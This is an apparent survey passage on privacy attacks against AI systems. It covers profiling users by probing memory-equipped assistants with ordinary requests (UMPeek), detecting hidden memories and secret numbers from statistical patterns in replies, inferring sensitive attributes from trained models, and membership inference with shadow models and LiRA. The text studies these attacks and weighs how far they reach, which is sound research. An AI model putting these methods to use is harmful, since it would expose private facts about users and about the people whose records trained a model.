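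*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) measured this build-up with ten invented users, each with about 147 personal facts. Models wrote messages to recipients such as employers and landlords, and a fact counted as leaked if any message revealed it to a recipient who had no need of it. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When it did every task five times, the figure reached 25.1%. If all the facts had been equally likely to leak, five rounds would have leaked about 40%. The lower result suggests that some facts leak readily and most rarely do, so extra rounds often repeat the same leaks.

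*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) also found diminishing returns, in systems where several AI agents exchange messages. In scripted conversations of up to 20 turns, about 62% of first-time disclosures came between the first turn and the third, and later turns added little. An observer who only waits for more replies may therefore soon stop learning anything new, and choosing the next question carefully works much better.

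### Testing a guess across different tasks

Li and colleagues built an attack, UMPeek, that chooses its questions this way. The attacker is someone the assistant is supposed to deal with, such as a collaborator or a service provider. They know nothing about the user at the start and may send only ordinary requests, so they cannot ask what the assistant remembers.

The attacker first lists the choices that a task leaves to the assistant, such as the type of food when it recommends a restaurant. If the assistant chose vegetarian restaurants when the request left the diet open, UMPeek records a vegetarian diet as a hypothesis, together with the choice that suggested it. A vegetarian recommendation is not evidence about the user if the request asked for vegetarian food.

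It then repeats the request and tries a different task, such as arranging catering, again without specifying a diet. Vegetarian catering supports the hypothesis, a meat-heavy menu contradicts it, and a reply that doesn't deal with food isn't counted as evidence either way. UMPeek favours requests that could settle several open hypotheses at once or separate two rival ones, so it may ask different questions about different users.

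At the end, UMPeek keeps a claim only if at least one visible choice supports it and no comparable choice contradicts it. A claim based on a recommendation must also either hold when the request is repeated or explain a choice in another task. UMPeek does not require this second test when the assistant openly links a choice to the user, so its results include some direct disclosure. For example, one assistant recommended an aquarium, saying that calm aquatic environments help the user focus. In a subtler case, the assistant answered a request for lesser-known places in Iceland with locations that suit photographers, and UMPeek correctly inferred an interest in travel photography.

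### How much UMPeek recovers

Li and colleagues score the attack with F1, which here combines precision (the share of the attack's claims that are correct) with recall (the share of the stored facts that it finds):

F1 = 2 × correct claims / (claims made + facts stored).

Suppose an assistant draws on four facts about a user, and the attack makes five claims, three of them correct. Precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. An attacker who makes many guesses may find more facts, but the wrong guesses lower F1. Claims are scored by word matching, so a correct claim in unfamiliar words can be marked wrong.

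The main test used 16,323 tasks from four collections, each run with three different memory systems. With at most 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.619 on average, while the best of seven earlier methods scored 0.100. The earlier methods were at a disadvantage because several of them try to extract stored text, which this set-up never exposes. One of the two that tied for best among them was the trait-guessing method of Staab and colleagues, which was designed to work from a person's own writing. The gap shows that older privacy tests would miss most of this leakage, but it is weaker evidence of how UMPeek would compare with another method built for the same task.

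Li and colleagues also removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered, using a smaller set of 3,072 cases that weighted every collection and memory system equally.

| What the attacker used | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the first reply | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| The first response and public descriptions of the task | 0.328 | 0.153 |
| A fixed sequence of follow-ups | 0.377 | 0.281 |
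| Adaptive follow-ups, without the final check on claims | 0.550 | 0.606 |
| The full attack | 0.634 | 0.651 |

The fixed sequence used as many follow-ups as the full attack, so most of the gap between them came from choosing better questions. The final check mainly removed wrong claims, but more than a third of the claims UMPeek kept still did not match a stored fact.

None of these variants attacked an assistant with an empty memory, a control that would show how many claims match by luck. For example, a guess that someone likes Italian food will often be right. The score of 0.153 gives some idea of what an informed guess can achieve without follow-ups, and the full attack scored much higher.

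The researchers then tried three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and Mem0. They gave each service the conversation histories of invented users, picked 20 facts that the service had kept, and allowed three requests per fact. UMPeek scored an average of 0.500, against 0.180 for the best earlier method. Each user had only one fact to find, so UMPeek found about 30 of the 60. One of the earlier methods found nearly as many (45%), but with a precision of only 11%. Twenty facts per service is a small sample, and on Google's service the margins of error for UMPeek and the other methods overlapped.

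These scores also apply only to facts that a service had stored. In a separate test of OpenClaw, a personal assistant program, the agents had stored 28 of the 206 facts that the researchers checked. The researchers attacked 25 of those 28, and in every case the assistant's first response contained a choice that matched the fact. For OpenClaw, what the program stored therefore mattered far more than how many questions the attacker asked.

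An observer can also profile a user from an agent's actions on the web. The attack in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) does this over a series of interactions, and its average F1 for recovering facts about invented users was 0.80 across 12 combinations of agent and language model. However, scores for individual users with the same agent ranged from zero to above 0.9, so the average is a poor predictor of the risk to any one person.

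### Learning how a stored fact changes a model's replies

UMPeek relies on choices that a person could interpret. Fairoze and colleagues look for any statistical difference between replies written with and without a fact in memory, including differences no reader would notice.

They define the problem as a game about a predicate, a statement that is either true or false, such as "the assistant's memory mentions a pregnancy". A referee gives an assistant a set of memories that the observer can't see. The observer sends a fixed number of permitted requests and may use earlier replies to choose later requests. The observer then guesses whether the statement is true, and wins if the guess is right.

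The observer prepares by practising on the same public model. They invent memories that include the fact and memories that leave it out, collect replies to both, and estimate how likely each reply is in either case. During the game, they calculate a likelihood for "true" and another for "false":

likelihood = P(reply 1 | request 1, answer) × … × P(reply k | request k, answer).

They guess whichever answer has the higher likelihood.

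Repeated questions let weak clues add up. Suppose an assistant mentions early mornings in 30% of its replies when its memory includes a new baby, and in 20% otherwise. Each reply that mentions them multiplies the odds of a baby by only 1.5, and each reply that doesn't multiplies the odds by 0.875. If 8 out of 20 replies mention them, the odds rise about fivefold (1.5^8 × 0.875^12 ≈ 5.2), which raises a 50% chance to 84%.

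Fairoze and colleagues call this rule optimal, but it can count the same evidence more than once, as with the simplified menu that reappeared every day. The assistant could also mention early mornings often to a user who has an early shift at work but no baby, and the rule would count that one coincidence eight times.

The observer may be able to develop the attack on a different model. *Context Inference Attacks Without Jailbreaks* used a weaker model as a stand-in for the target and sent only harmless queries. With black-box access, the attack succeeded up to 80% of the time against models that handle both images and text, and did better with more queries.

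### Detecting fifteen memories

To test the idea on personal information, Fairoze and colleagues took 15 memories from one of the invented users in *CIMemories*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random selection of these memories and had it write routine messages, then trained a small language model to judge from the text whether Claude had been given each memory. For comparison, they had a second language model, with no special training, check the text for explicit repetition of each memory.

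One message to a review committee explained changes in the user's productivity. It mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, and both methods detected the memory that this detail came from. The assistant's memory also recorded that the user had read two books about adoption. The trained classifier detected this memory too, although the message did not mention adoption.

| Method | Memories detected | False alarms | Advantage |
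|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, normal threshold | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
| Trained classifier, strict threshold | 14.0% | 2.4% | 0.116 |
| Judge looking for repetition | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |

At the normal threshold, the classifier raises so many false alarms that a positive result only doubles the odds that the memory is present. An even chance becomes 67%, and a 5% chance becomes about 10%. At the strict threshold, a positive result raises an even chance to 85%, compared with 77% for the judge. However, the classifier misses 86% of the memories at that threshold. The classifier is better than the judge at both thresholds, but neither gives an observer much certainty about one person.

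The judge was also a fairly weak baseline, because its task was to find repetition. A careful reader might infer a memory from hints in the message, as the guesser did in the InferPriv experiment. The results therefore don't show how much of the classifier's advantage comes from statistical patterns that such a reader would miss.

### How avoiding a secret can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues found much stronger leakage with secret numbers. They told eight models, released in 2025 and early 2026, to keep a number confidential and then gave them unrelated tasks. All eight refused every direct request for it. But when the task was to produce random numbers, many of the models avoided the secret one, and a trained classifier could learn to spot what was missing. The researchers call this avoidance suppression and measure it as

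suppression = 1 − (how often the model produces the secret) / (how often chance would produce it).

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.63 for two-digit secrets. In 1,000 random two-digit numbers, any particular number should appear about ten times. At that score, the secret number would appear about four times.

With the most revealing type of request, the classifiers recovered every two-digit test secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, they recovered 82% from Claude and 44% from Gemini. Two smaller models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, leaked nothing measurable at that length.

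Models that suppressed the secret more also tended to leak more. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically. Most of this correlation reflects the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three models that the researchers class as leaky in this comparison, the correlation was 0.50, but three models are too few for this to be evidence of a relationship. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secrets slightly more than Claude but leaked less.

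A further test supports suppression as the cause of the leak. The researchers put other numbers of the same length in the model's context, and the classifier recovered only the one that the model had to protect. If being in the context were enough to make a number leak, the classifier should have recovered the others too.

Stronger instructions often increased leakage. The classifier recovered 64% of Claude's secret digits under a long, formal confidentiality policy and 5% under a one-line request, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers had trained the classifier on a different instruction, so part of the drop may have occurred because it failed to recognise a new pattern. But Claude's measured suppression also almost disappeared under casual wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked about equally under every wording.

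Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found the same effect in ordinary prose. They gave seven models a secret word and asked for a short story. Another model then saw two stories and picked the one it thought was written by a model given a particular word, so random guessing would be right half the time. When the instruction was simply not to reveal or hint at the word, the guesser was right 78% of the time for stories by Claude Opus 4.6. None of the stories contained the word, but their settings and images suggested it.

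Telling Claude to avoid anything associated with the word lowered accuracy to 25%. Given the word "patience", for example, Claude wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. This accuracy is below the 50% expected from chance, so an observer who reversed every answer would be right 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 50% for six of the seven models given this instruction.

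To exploit this, the observer has to know that the model is avoiding the word, so that they can reverse their answers. They also need candidates to choose between. When the guesser had to name the word without options, it succeeded in 45 of 210 attempts under the milder instruction and 2 of 210 under the stronger one. Active avoidance therefore gives little protection against an observer who already suspects something specific, though it works well against one who has no idea what the secret is. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models told much the same jokes whatever the word was.

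Database researchers met a similar problem long before language models. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) studies databases that refuse a question when the answer would expose someone's private data. Suppose a database has revealed that the highest of three salaries is £90,000, then refuses to give the higher of the first two. If that were also £90,000, the database could safely answer, because the answer would not show which of the two people earns it. The refusal therefore reveals that the third person earns £90,000. The remedy is to base each refusal only on information the person asking already has.

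### What the observer has to know

The attack by Fairoze and colleagues requires the observer to know which model the assistant uses and to be able to query it freely, which is realistic for popular commercial models. Collecting the practice replies for two-digit secrets cost between about $3 and $523 per model, and the observer can use the resulting classifier against anyone whose assistant runs on that model. The observer doesn't need the exact wording of the assistant's confidentiality instructions, although the results with different wordings show that it can matter a great deal.

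The observer also has to know what kind of secret to look for. In the number experiments, the observer knew the secret's length, and the assistant's instructions specified one value to protect. A general instruction to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. The secrets were also random, whereas real ones such as dates of birth follow patterns that could make them easier or harder to recover.

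Placing the secret among other details sometimes made it harder to recover. When the number was one line in a cluttered memory file, exact recovery of two-digit secrets fell from 38% to 3% for Claude and from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it stayed between 54% and 62% in every arrangement tested. Real assistants hold many details about their users, so the results from a bare prompt probably overstate the risk for some models.

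The test on memories requires more knowledge of the user, because the classifier learned from messages written for the same invented user, with different selections of the same 15 memories. An observer would rarely know a stranger's other memories so well. Fairoze and colleagues tested only this profile, so it is unclear how well the classifier would work on somebody new.

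## Inferring a sensitive attribute from a trained model

A trained model can reveal private traits of people who have never used it, because it learned from their records. In the basic attack, an observer knows everything in someone's record except one sensitive attribute and uses the model to infer it. The hard part is telling whether the model revealed something specific to that person or only a pattern that holds for everyone like them.

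### Trying each possible value

Suppose a hospital publishes a model that predicts how much of a drug a patient needs from their age, weight and variant of a certain gene. An observer knows a patient's age, weight and actual dose, which is 33 mg a week, but not the variant. The observer runs the record through the model once with each variant, compares the predictions with the real dose, and scores each variant:

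score = how well the prediction fits × how common the variant is.

| Variant tried | Predicted dose | Error | Fit | Share of patients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 25 mg | 8 mg | 0.278 | 70% | 0.195 |
| Rare | 35 mg | 2 mg | 0.923 | 30% | 0.277 |

The fit is the height of a bell curve at that error, as a fraction of its peak, for a model whose typical error is 5 mg. The rare variant has the higher score, and its probability rises from 30% to 0.277 / (0.277 + 0.195), or about 59%. If the model's typical error were 8 mg, the common variant would have the higher score, so the observer can infer less from a less accurate model.

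An observer who doesn't know the patient's weight can also try every plausible weight and add up the scores for each variant. *Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that studies typically assume the observer knows every attribute except the target, which makes the task easier.

### The warfarin study

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, carried out what *DeSIA* (2025) describes as the first attack of this kind on a machine-learning model. They attacked a formula for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can leave a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect the dose, so medical researchers include them in dosing formulas.

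The researchers fitted a linear formula to the records of 2,644 patients and set aside those of another 853. The records came from 21 sites in nine countries and were already public without names, so they stood in for the private data behind other published formulas. The observer knew a patient's stable dose and either basic facts (age, race, height and weight) or everything in the record except the two genes.

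Always guessing the most common of the three VKORC1 combinations was right for 36% of patients, while the attack was right for up to 58%. For CYP2C9, always guessing the most common combination was right 75% of the time, and the attack was no more accurate than that.

The 22-point gain on VKORC1 is weaker evidence of a leak than it appears, because the 36% baseline ignores everything the observer already knew about the patient. VKORC1 variants are much more common in some ancestral groups than in others, so an observer who knew a patient's race could beat 36% without any dosing formula. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a separate regression directly on the patient data to predict the gene, and it was about five points more accurate than the attack. An observer with similar records from elsewhere would therefore have had little use for the formula. *DeSIA* calls this difficulty "the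 imputation issue".

The attack was only about three points less accurate on the 853 patients held back from training than on the training patients. It therefore achieved roughly 19 of the 22 points on people whose records were not used to create the formula. Most of what the formula revealed was about warfarin patients in general. The other three points probably reflect a little information about the training patients in particular rather than chance, because the researchers repeated the split 100 times and the attack was still more accurate on the training patients on average.

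### Comparing members with non-members

Yeom and colleagues turned the comparison with held-back patients into a formal measure:

attribute advantage = success rate on members − success rate on non-members.

Members are the people in the training data, and non-members are other people from the same population. The researchers considered measuring the attack against the best possible guess without the model, as earlier work had done. They decided against it because a model that had learned a true general trend would then count as leaking its training data.

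The two comparisons work best together. Suppose that imputation gives the right value for 70% of people, and that an observer with access to the model gets 72% right among members and 72% among non-members. The model has helped by two points. But it never saw the non-members' records, so its help with them can only come from patterns that hold across the population, and members gain nothing beyond that. The attribute advantage is zero. Other results would point to memorisation:

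| Imputation | Members | Non-members | Gain from population patterns | Gain from memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 72% | 2 points | 0 |
| 70% | 78% | 72% | 2 points | 6 points |
| 70% | 76% | 70% | 0 | 6 points |

These readings assume large random samples of both groups. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the gap between their success rates has a margin of error of about four points, so a measured gap of two points could be due to chance.

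Equal averages also can't rule out memorisation of a few people. If the model had memorised 1% of its records perfectly and the observer guessed all of those correctly, members' overall success would rise by only 0.3 points. Retraining the model without those people and repeating the attack on them would be a more direct test.

Yeom and colleagues also found that the extra risk to members depends on overfitting, where a model predicts its training records more accurately than new ones, and on how strongly the sensitive attribute affects the prediction. For an attribute with two equally common values and a model whose typical error is 1 unit for members and 2 for everyone else, their formula gives the following success rates for the attack:

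| Effect of the attribute on the prediction | Members | Non-members | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units | 54% | 52% | 2 points |
| 2 units | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| 10 units | Almost 100% | 99% | Under 1 point |

If the trait has only a weak effect on the model's output, the effect is too small to distinguish from the model's errors, both for people in the training data and for people outside it. If the effect is very strong, the attack succeeds against almost everyone in both groups, so the gap between their success rates nearly vanishes. An attribute advantage near zero can therefore mean either that the model reveals nothing about the trait or that it reveals the trait of anyone whose other details the observer knows.

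On a version of the warfarin data with 4,819 patients, the attack's advantage grew as the model overfitted more. A different attack did better by trying each gene variant and using membership inference to judge which completed record had been in the training data. On Netflix ratings, where the target was whether someone had rated a particular film, none of the attacks worked well.

### How much the model adds to imputation

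Jayaraman and Evans made the comparison with imputation on a much larger scale. They built two data sets, one of 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals and one of about 1.7 million US census records. They trained a neural network on 50,000 records from each. The hospital network predicted a patient's surgical procedure, and the census network predicted whether a person earned over $90,000.

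The most accurate black-box attack tested multiplied the model's confidence by the probability from imputation, and was one to five points more accurate than imputation alone across four tests.

Because average accuracy can hide the risk to a minority, the researchers also had the observer pick, from 10,000 people in the training data, the 100 most likely to be Hispanic (in the hospital data, where 28% were) or Asian (in the census data, where 6% were). The observer had between 50 and 5,000 complete records of other people from the same population. The table shows the share of picks that were correct.

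| Target and records held | Imputation | Imputation and model outputs | Model's neurons alone | Imputation and neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 49% | 64% |
| Hispanic, 500 | 39% | 42% | 52% | 51% |
| Hispanic, 50 | 24% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
| Asian, 5,000 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 87% |
| Asian, 500 | 25% | 27% | 82% | 85% |
| Asian, 50 | 55% | 60% | 67% | 73% |

With black-box access, the model's outputs alone were no better than random picks, and combining them with imputation usually made no difference beyond the margin of error. White-box access was more useful. The observer used their own records to find the ten neurons whose activity best tracked the trait, then ranked people by how active those neurons were. With 5,000 records, this method revealed almost nothing new, but with 500 or fewer it was far better than imputation.

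Some of that advantage probably comes from poor imputation. With 50 records, the imputation program picked Hispanic patients less often than chance would. On the census data, it did worse with 500 records than with 50, which should not happen with a well-designed method. A more careful statistician would surely beat 25% with the same 500 records, so the gap between 25% and 82% overstates how much the model leaked.

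The neurons also exposed particular people whom imputation would have missed. In the hospital data, an average of 76 patients seemed unlikely to be Hispanic from their other details but scored very highly on the neurons, and about 39 of them were Hispanic. Jayaraman and Evans removed those 39 from the training data and retrained the network. About 23 were still exposed, although the new network was not trained on their records, and about 11 others were newly exposed. The network had evidently learned what Hispanic patients' records tend to look like in the population.

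Two further results support that reading. Training with differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one record on the model, barely changed the attack's success. In the models trained this way, the neurons also worked about equally well on members and non-members of the training data (49% and 48% correct for the hospital data).

### Traits the model was never trained to predict

Some neurons in the hospital network tracked ethnicity, which is not surprising because ethnicity was one of the network's inputs. Song and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* that a network can also encode traits that are neither its inputs nor its targets. They call this overlearning.

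A neural network that classifies photographs works in layers. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and the last list determines the answer. In this attack, the observer sees the last list but not the photograph. This can happen when a phone runs the first layers and sends only the resulting numbers to a company's server, which some engineers propose as a way to protect privacy. The observer runs other photographs, labelled with the sensitive trait, through the same layers and trains a second classifier to predict the trait from the numbers.

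| What the network was trained to predict | What the observer inferred | Commonest answer | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a face | Race | 43% | 62% |
| Gender, from a face | Which of 500 people it was | 1% | 34% |
| Mortality risk, from medical records | Age, in nine brackets | 16% | 33% |
| Age, from a tweet | Which of 151 people wrote it | 7% | 38% |

Race and gender were almost unrelated in the data, so learning race would have done little to help the network predict gender. Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, and the attack still identified the race of new faces about 61% to 62% of the time. These networks couldn't have learned race as a category, since they had seen only one. They had learned general features that distinguish faces, which are useful for many tasks. The early layers of a gender classifier and a race classifier also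 learned very similar features early in training. Song and Shmatikov conjecture that varied training data lead a network to learn such general features.

Guessing the most common answer is a reasonable baseline here, because the observer has no other information except perhaps the predicted gender. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) makes the test stricter by randomly shuffling the trait labels and repeating the attack, which shows how large an improvement can arise by chance.

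Developers can try to remove a trait by penalising the network during training whenever a second network recovers that trait. Song and Shmatikov conclude that such censoring fails, but their figures are more mixed. One method cut the recognition of individuals from 34% to 11%, while accuracy at predicting gender fell only from 98.8% to 97.7%. An improved attack then raised recognition to 16%, still less than half the original rate. Race was harder to hide, as another method cut the attack's accuracy from 62% to 53% and the improved attack raised it to 59%. Developers also have to know in advance which traits to censor and have examples of them in the training data.

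Overlearning mainly exposes the person in the new photograph and reveals little about the people in the training set. It also requires more access than a black-box observer has. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) still assumes full access to the model and a set of labelled examples. However, many developers publish their models in full, and anyone can adapt a published network to a new purpose. Song and Shmatikov turned their gender classifier into one that recognised individuals, using a labelled set 2% to 10% the size of the original training data and without needing the original photographs. The adapted classifier was 7 to 15 points more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same small set.

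### Who is most exposed

An attack that does no better than imputation on average may still work well on particular groups. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) found that the most exposed groups are those in which the sensitive trait correlates most strongly with the model's output. In one experiment, they trained models on census records to predict high or low income, and the attacks tried to infer marital status. They chose the training records so that the correlation between income and marital status was stronger among men than among women, or the reverse. The attacks worked better on the group with the stronger correlation.

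In a group where half the people are married and half have a high income, the two traits might have a correlation of 0.4. Someone who knows only whether a person has a high income could then guess their marital status correctly 70% of the time. This rises to 80% at a correlation of 0.6 and 95% at 0.9.

An observer can find the exposed groups without knowing anyone's marital status. They submit each record twice, once as married and once as single, and compare the model's confidence. For people with high incomes, the model tends to be more confident when the record lists them as married. The difference is larger in groups where marital status and income are more strongly linked, so comparing the differences ranks the groups by risk. Kabir and colleagues then aimed the attack only at the top-ranked groups, which made it substantially more accurate and reduced the number of queries it needed.

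They also argue that Jayaraman and Evans tested imputation under conditions that were too favourable, because a real observer would rarely have records that match the training data. In their test, 52% of the people in the training data had the sensitive trait, and two black-box attacks that needed no outside records were right about 70% of the time. Imputation did better than both attacks when the observer's sample had a similar share of people with the trait, but worse than both when the share was only 10% or 20%, even with 5,000 records.

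A mismatch that large is a weak argument for the attacks, since an observer could often look up the true share in published statistics and correct for it. The researchers' other concern is more persuasive, that a sample can match the population overall and still misrepresent the link between trait and output within, say, one occupation. Few published statistics would reveal that error. Newer attacks therefore beat imputation mainly when the observer's own data are poor. Neither study shows a black-box attack that clearly beats imputation from good data.

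### Whether population inference is a privacy harm

Most of the success in these experiments comes from what a model reveals about a population. Researchers disagree about whether that violates anyone's privacy.

One side regards this kind of inference as ordinary science, a view for which Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Frank McSherry. Once researchers discover that a gene lowers the warfarin dose people need, anyone who knows a patient's dose can better guess whether the patient has that gene, even if the patient took part in no study. The only way to prevent that guess is to suppress the discovery, which would also prevent safer dosing. On this view, privacy protection should ensure that taking part in a study does not expose a person, and comparing members with non-members measures that exposure.

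The same argument arose over the 2020 US census. The Census Bureau had justified stronger protection partly by showing that it could reconstruct individual records from published tables. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) recounts that assigning people the majority race or ethnicity did as well, so the reconstruction showed no vulnerability by this baseline. In 2021, when Kenny and colleagues criticised the new protection, a group of privacy and cryptography experts accused them of "a common but serious mistake" in a reply titled *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*.

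Jayaraman and Evans report that the computer scientist Graham Cormode, by contrast, argued in 2011 that a model creates a privacy risk whenever it allows a more accurate inference about an individual, whether or not that individual was in the training data. Someone who loses a job because an employer guessed their illness is harmed just as much when the guess came from other people's records. They also could not have prevented it by withholding their own data.

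Jayaraman and Evans take a middle position that fits the evidence better than either extreme. If the relevant pattern is already public, releasing a model that contains it adds no risk. But many patterns are not public, and a hospital or an insurer may hold the only data that reveals them. Releasing its model then lets outsiders make inferences they could not have made on their own. A developer has to weigh this risk before releasing the model, whether or not it is called a privacy violation. A low attribute advantage is no reason to skip that step, since the attack in the warfarin study was right about 55% of the time even for patients whose records the formula had never used.

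The choice of remedy still depends on whether a model has memorised records or learned a population pattern. If it has memorised records, its developer can limit the effect of each record during training or leave out the people most at risk. Neither step removes a population pattern, because the model would still learn it from everyone else. The remaining options are to restrict who can use the model and how much of its output they see, or to accept the risk because the model is useful enough.

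## Deciding whether a person's record was in the training data

An observer who has someone's complete record has no attributes left to infer, but may still want to know whether a developer trained a model on it. Membership inference can help answer this question because models tend to respond slightly differently to records they were trained on than to new ones.

Membership in the training data can expose a condition that the record does not mention, as with the model trained on HIV patients. Suppose an insurer holds a customer's age, weight and blood tests. If it finds that an addiction clinic trained a model on that record, it learns that the customer was a patient there. If a model's training data covered every hospital in a country, membership would reveal little more than that someone had once been in hospital.

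Specialist clinics have few patients, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that models trained on small groups of patients often memorise more.

People can also use the same methods on their own behalf, for example to gather evidence when they suspect a company of training on their records without permission.

### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game. A referee draws records at random from a population, trains a model on them and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee picks one of the training records; otherwise, the referee draws a new record from the same population. The observer receives the record, queries the model and guesses how the coin landed, which random guessing would get right half the time.

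Members and non-members have to come from the same population. If they differ in some other way, such as their date, an observer can tell them apart without learning anything from the model.

### A threshold on the loss

The simplest attack, by Yeom and colleagues, uses the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a record:

loss = −ln(probability the model gives to the correct answer).

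A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.01, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so the attack flags any record whose loss is below a threshold.

This attack's weakness is that some records, such as a clear photograph of a ship, have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on a classifier trained on 25,000 small photographs. Of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly fewer than random guessing would give. Of the 1% with the highest loss, none were members. The attack could therefore identify photographs left out of the training data, but not those included in it.

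### Shadow models

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used a trained classifier instead of a threshold. The observer doesn't know which records trained the real model, so they train several imitations of it, called shadow models, on their own data. They run each shadow model on records from its training set and on other records, label the outputs "in" or "out", and train the classifier to tell the two apart. They then run the target's record through the real model and use the classifier to predict whether the output is "in" or "out".

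The observer needs suitable data to train the shadow models, such as similar records or statistics about the population. If they have neither, they can start with random records and keep changing them until the real model classifies them confidently.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on models they built with Google's and Amazon's commercial training services. With 10,000 shopping records per model, its median accuracy was 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon, compared with 50% for guessing. With shadow models trained only on invented data, it still reached 90% for Google. For records of hospital stays in Texas, accuracy was over 70%.

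These averages do not show whether the attack can identify anyone with confidence. The classifier also applies the same rule to every record with the same correct answer, so it still mistakes easy records outside the training data for members.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' attack, LiRA, judges each record by its own standard. The observer trains many shadow models, half of them with the target's record and half without it. They note how confident each one is in the correct answer for that record, and convert this confidence, p, to a score:

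score = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The conversion spreads out confidences close to 0% and 100%, and the resulting scores roughly follow a bell curve. The observer fits one curve to the scores from shadow models that trained on the record and another to the scores from those that didn't. They then query the real model and compare the heights of the two curves at the real model's score.

Suppose that the scores for one patient's record average 3 with the record in the training data and 1 without it, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 1. These averages correspond to confidences of 95% and 73%. The real model is 97% confident, which is a score of 3.5:

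ratio = e^(−(3.5 − 3)²/2) / e^(−(3.5 − 1)²/2) = e³ ≈ 20.

The score is 20 times as likely if the patient is a member. An observer who started with even odds can now be 95% sure. But if only one record in a thousand is a member, the probability rises from 0.1% to 2%. Getting from 0.1% to 95% would take a likelihood ratio of about 19,000. That requires a score of 6.9, which fewer than one member in 20,000 would have. Differential privacy protects members by limiting how large these ratios can get.

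For a different record, the same score can be evidence against membership. If an easy record averaged 6 when it was in the training data and 5 when it was not, a score of 3.5 would be about seven times as likely for a non-member. A loss threshold would classify both records the same way.

Carlini and colleagues compared the three attacks on two collections of photographs and one of Wikipedia text. The table shows the share of members that each attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

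| Attack | Photographs, 10 categories | Photographs, 100 categories | Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shadow models with one classifier | 0.3% | 1.6% | Not tested |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

On the ten-category photographs, the attacks had average accuracies between 59% and 64%, so comparing them by accuracy would have missed most of LiRA's advantage.

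Jebreel and colleagues proposed a standard that at least 95% of positive calls must be correct when one candidate in ten is a member. Based on these results, LiRA would meet it on the hundred-category photographs, with about 97% correct, but not on the ten-category ones, with about 90%.

LiRA used 256 shadow models in these tests. Each photograph classifier took six minutes to train, so training all of them took about a day of computing. A version that needs less computing uses only shadow models trained without the target's record, which the observer can prepare before choosing a target. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, this version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full one.

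Developers can roughly estimate the risk without running an attack by comparing a model's average loss on new records with its average loss on training records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio between the two is closely related to LiRA's success. However, because these losses are averages, the ratio can miss the risk to the most exposed people. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, a model that classified 90% of new photographs correctly was easier to attack at very low false-positive rates than one that classified 65% correctly, though both had fitted their training data perfectly.

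### Why early results on language models misled

Training even one large language model is too expensive for most researchers, so most attacks on these models use variants of the loss, such as how well the model predicts each word of a text, instead of shadow models. Studies usually report AUC, the pair-ranking score used for Facebook Likes. Here it is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. The two bell curves in the LiRA example would give an AUC of 0.92.

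Several early studies reported scores of about 0.8, but their members and non-members often came from different periods. One popular test, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that blind methods, which never query the model, can separate such groups using the text alone. On WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best published attack did. It relied on differences between articles from the two periods and had no information about any model's training.

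*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that removing duplicates can create a similar problem. A collection may contain two near-identical copies of a rare document. If both land in the training set, the developer deletes one, but if both land in the held-out set and the developer checks that set only against the training set, both survive. Pairs of copies then appear only among non-members. On some collections cleaned this way, a word-counting classifier scored as high as 0.86.

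### Controlled tests on pretrained models

Wang and colleagues found a cleaner way to choose the two groups. Developers shuffle the training texts before pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge general collection. A copy of the model saved partway through has seen only a random part of that collection. The researchers used texts this copy had seen as members and texts that came later in training as non-members.

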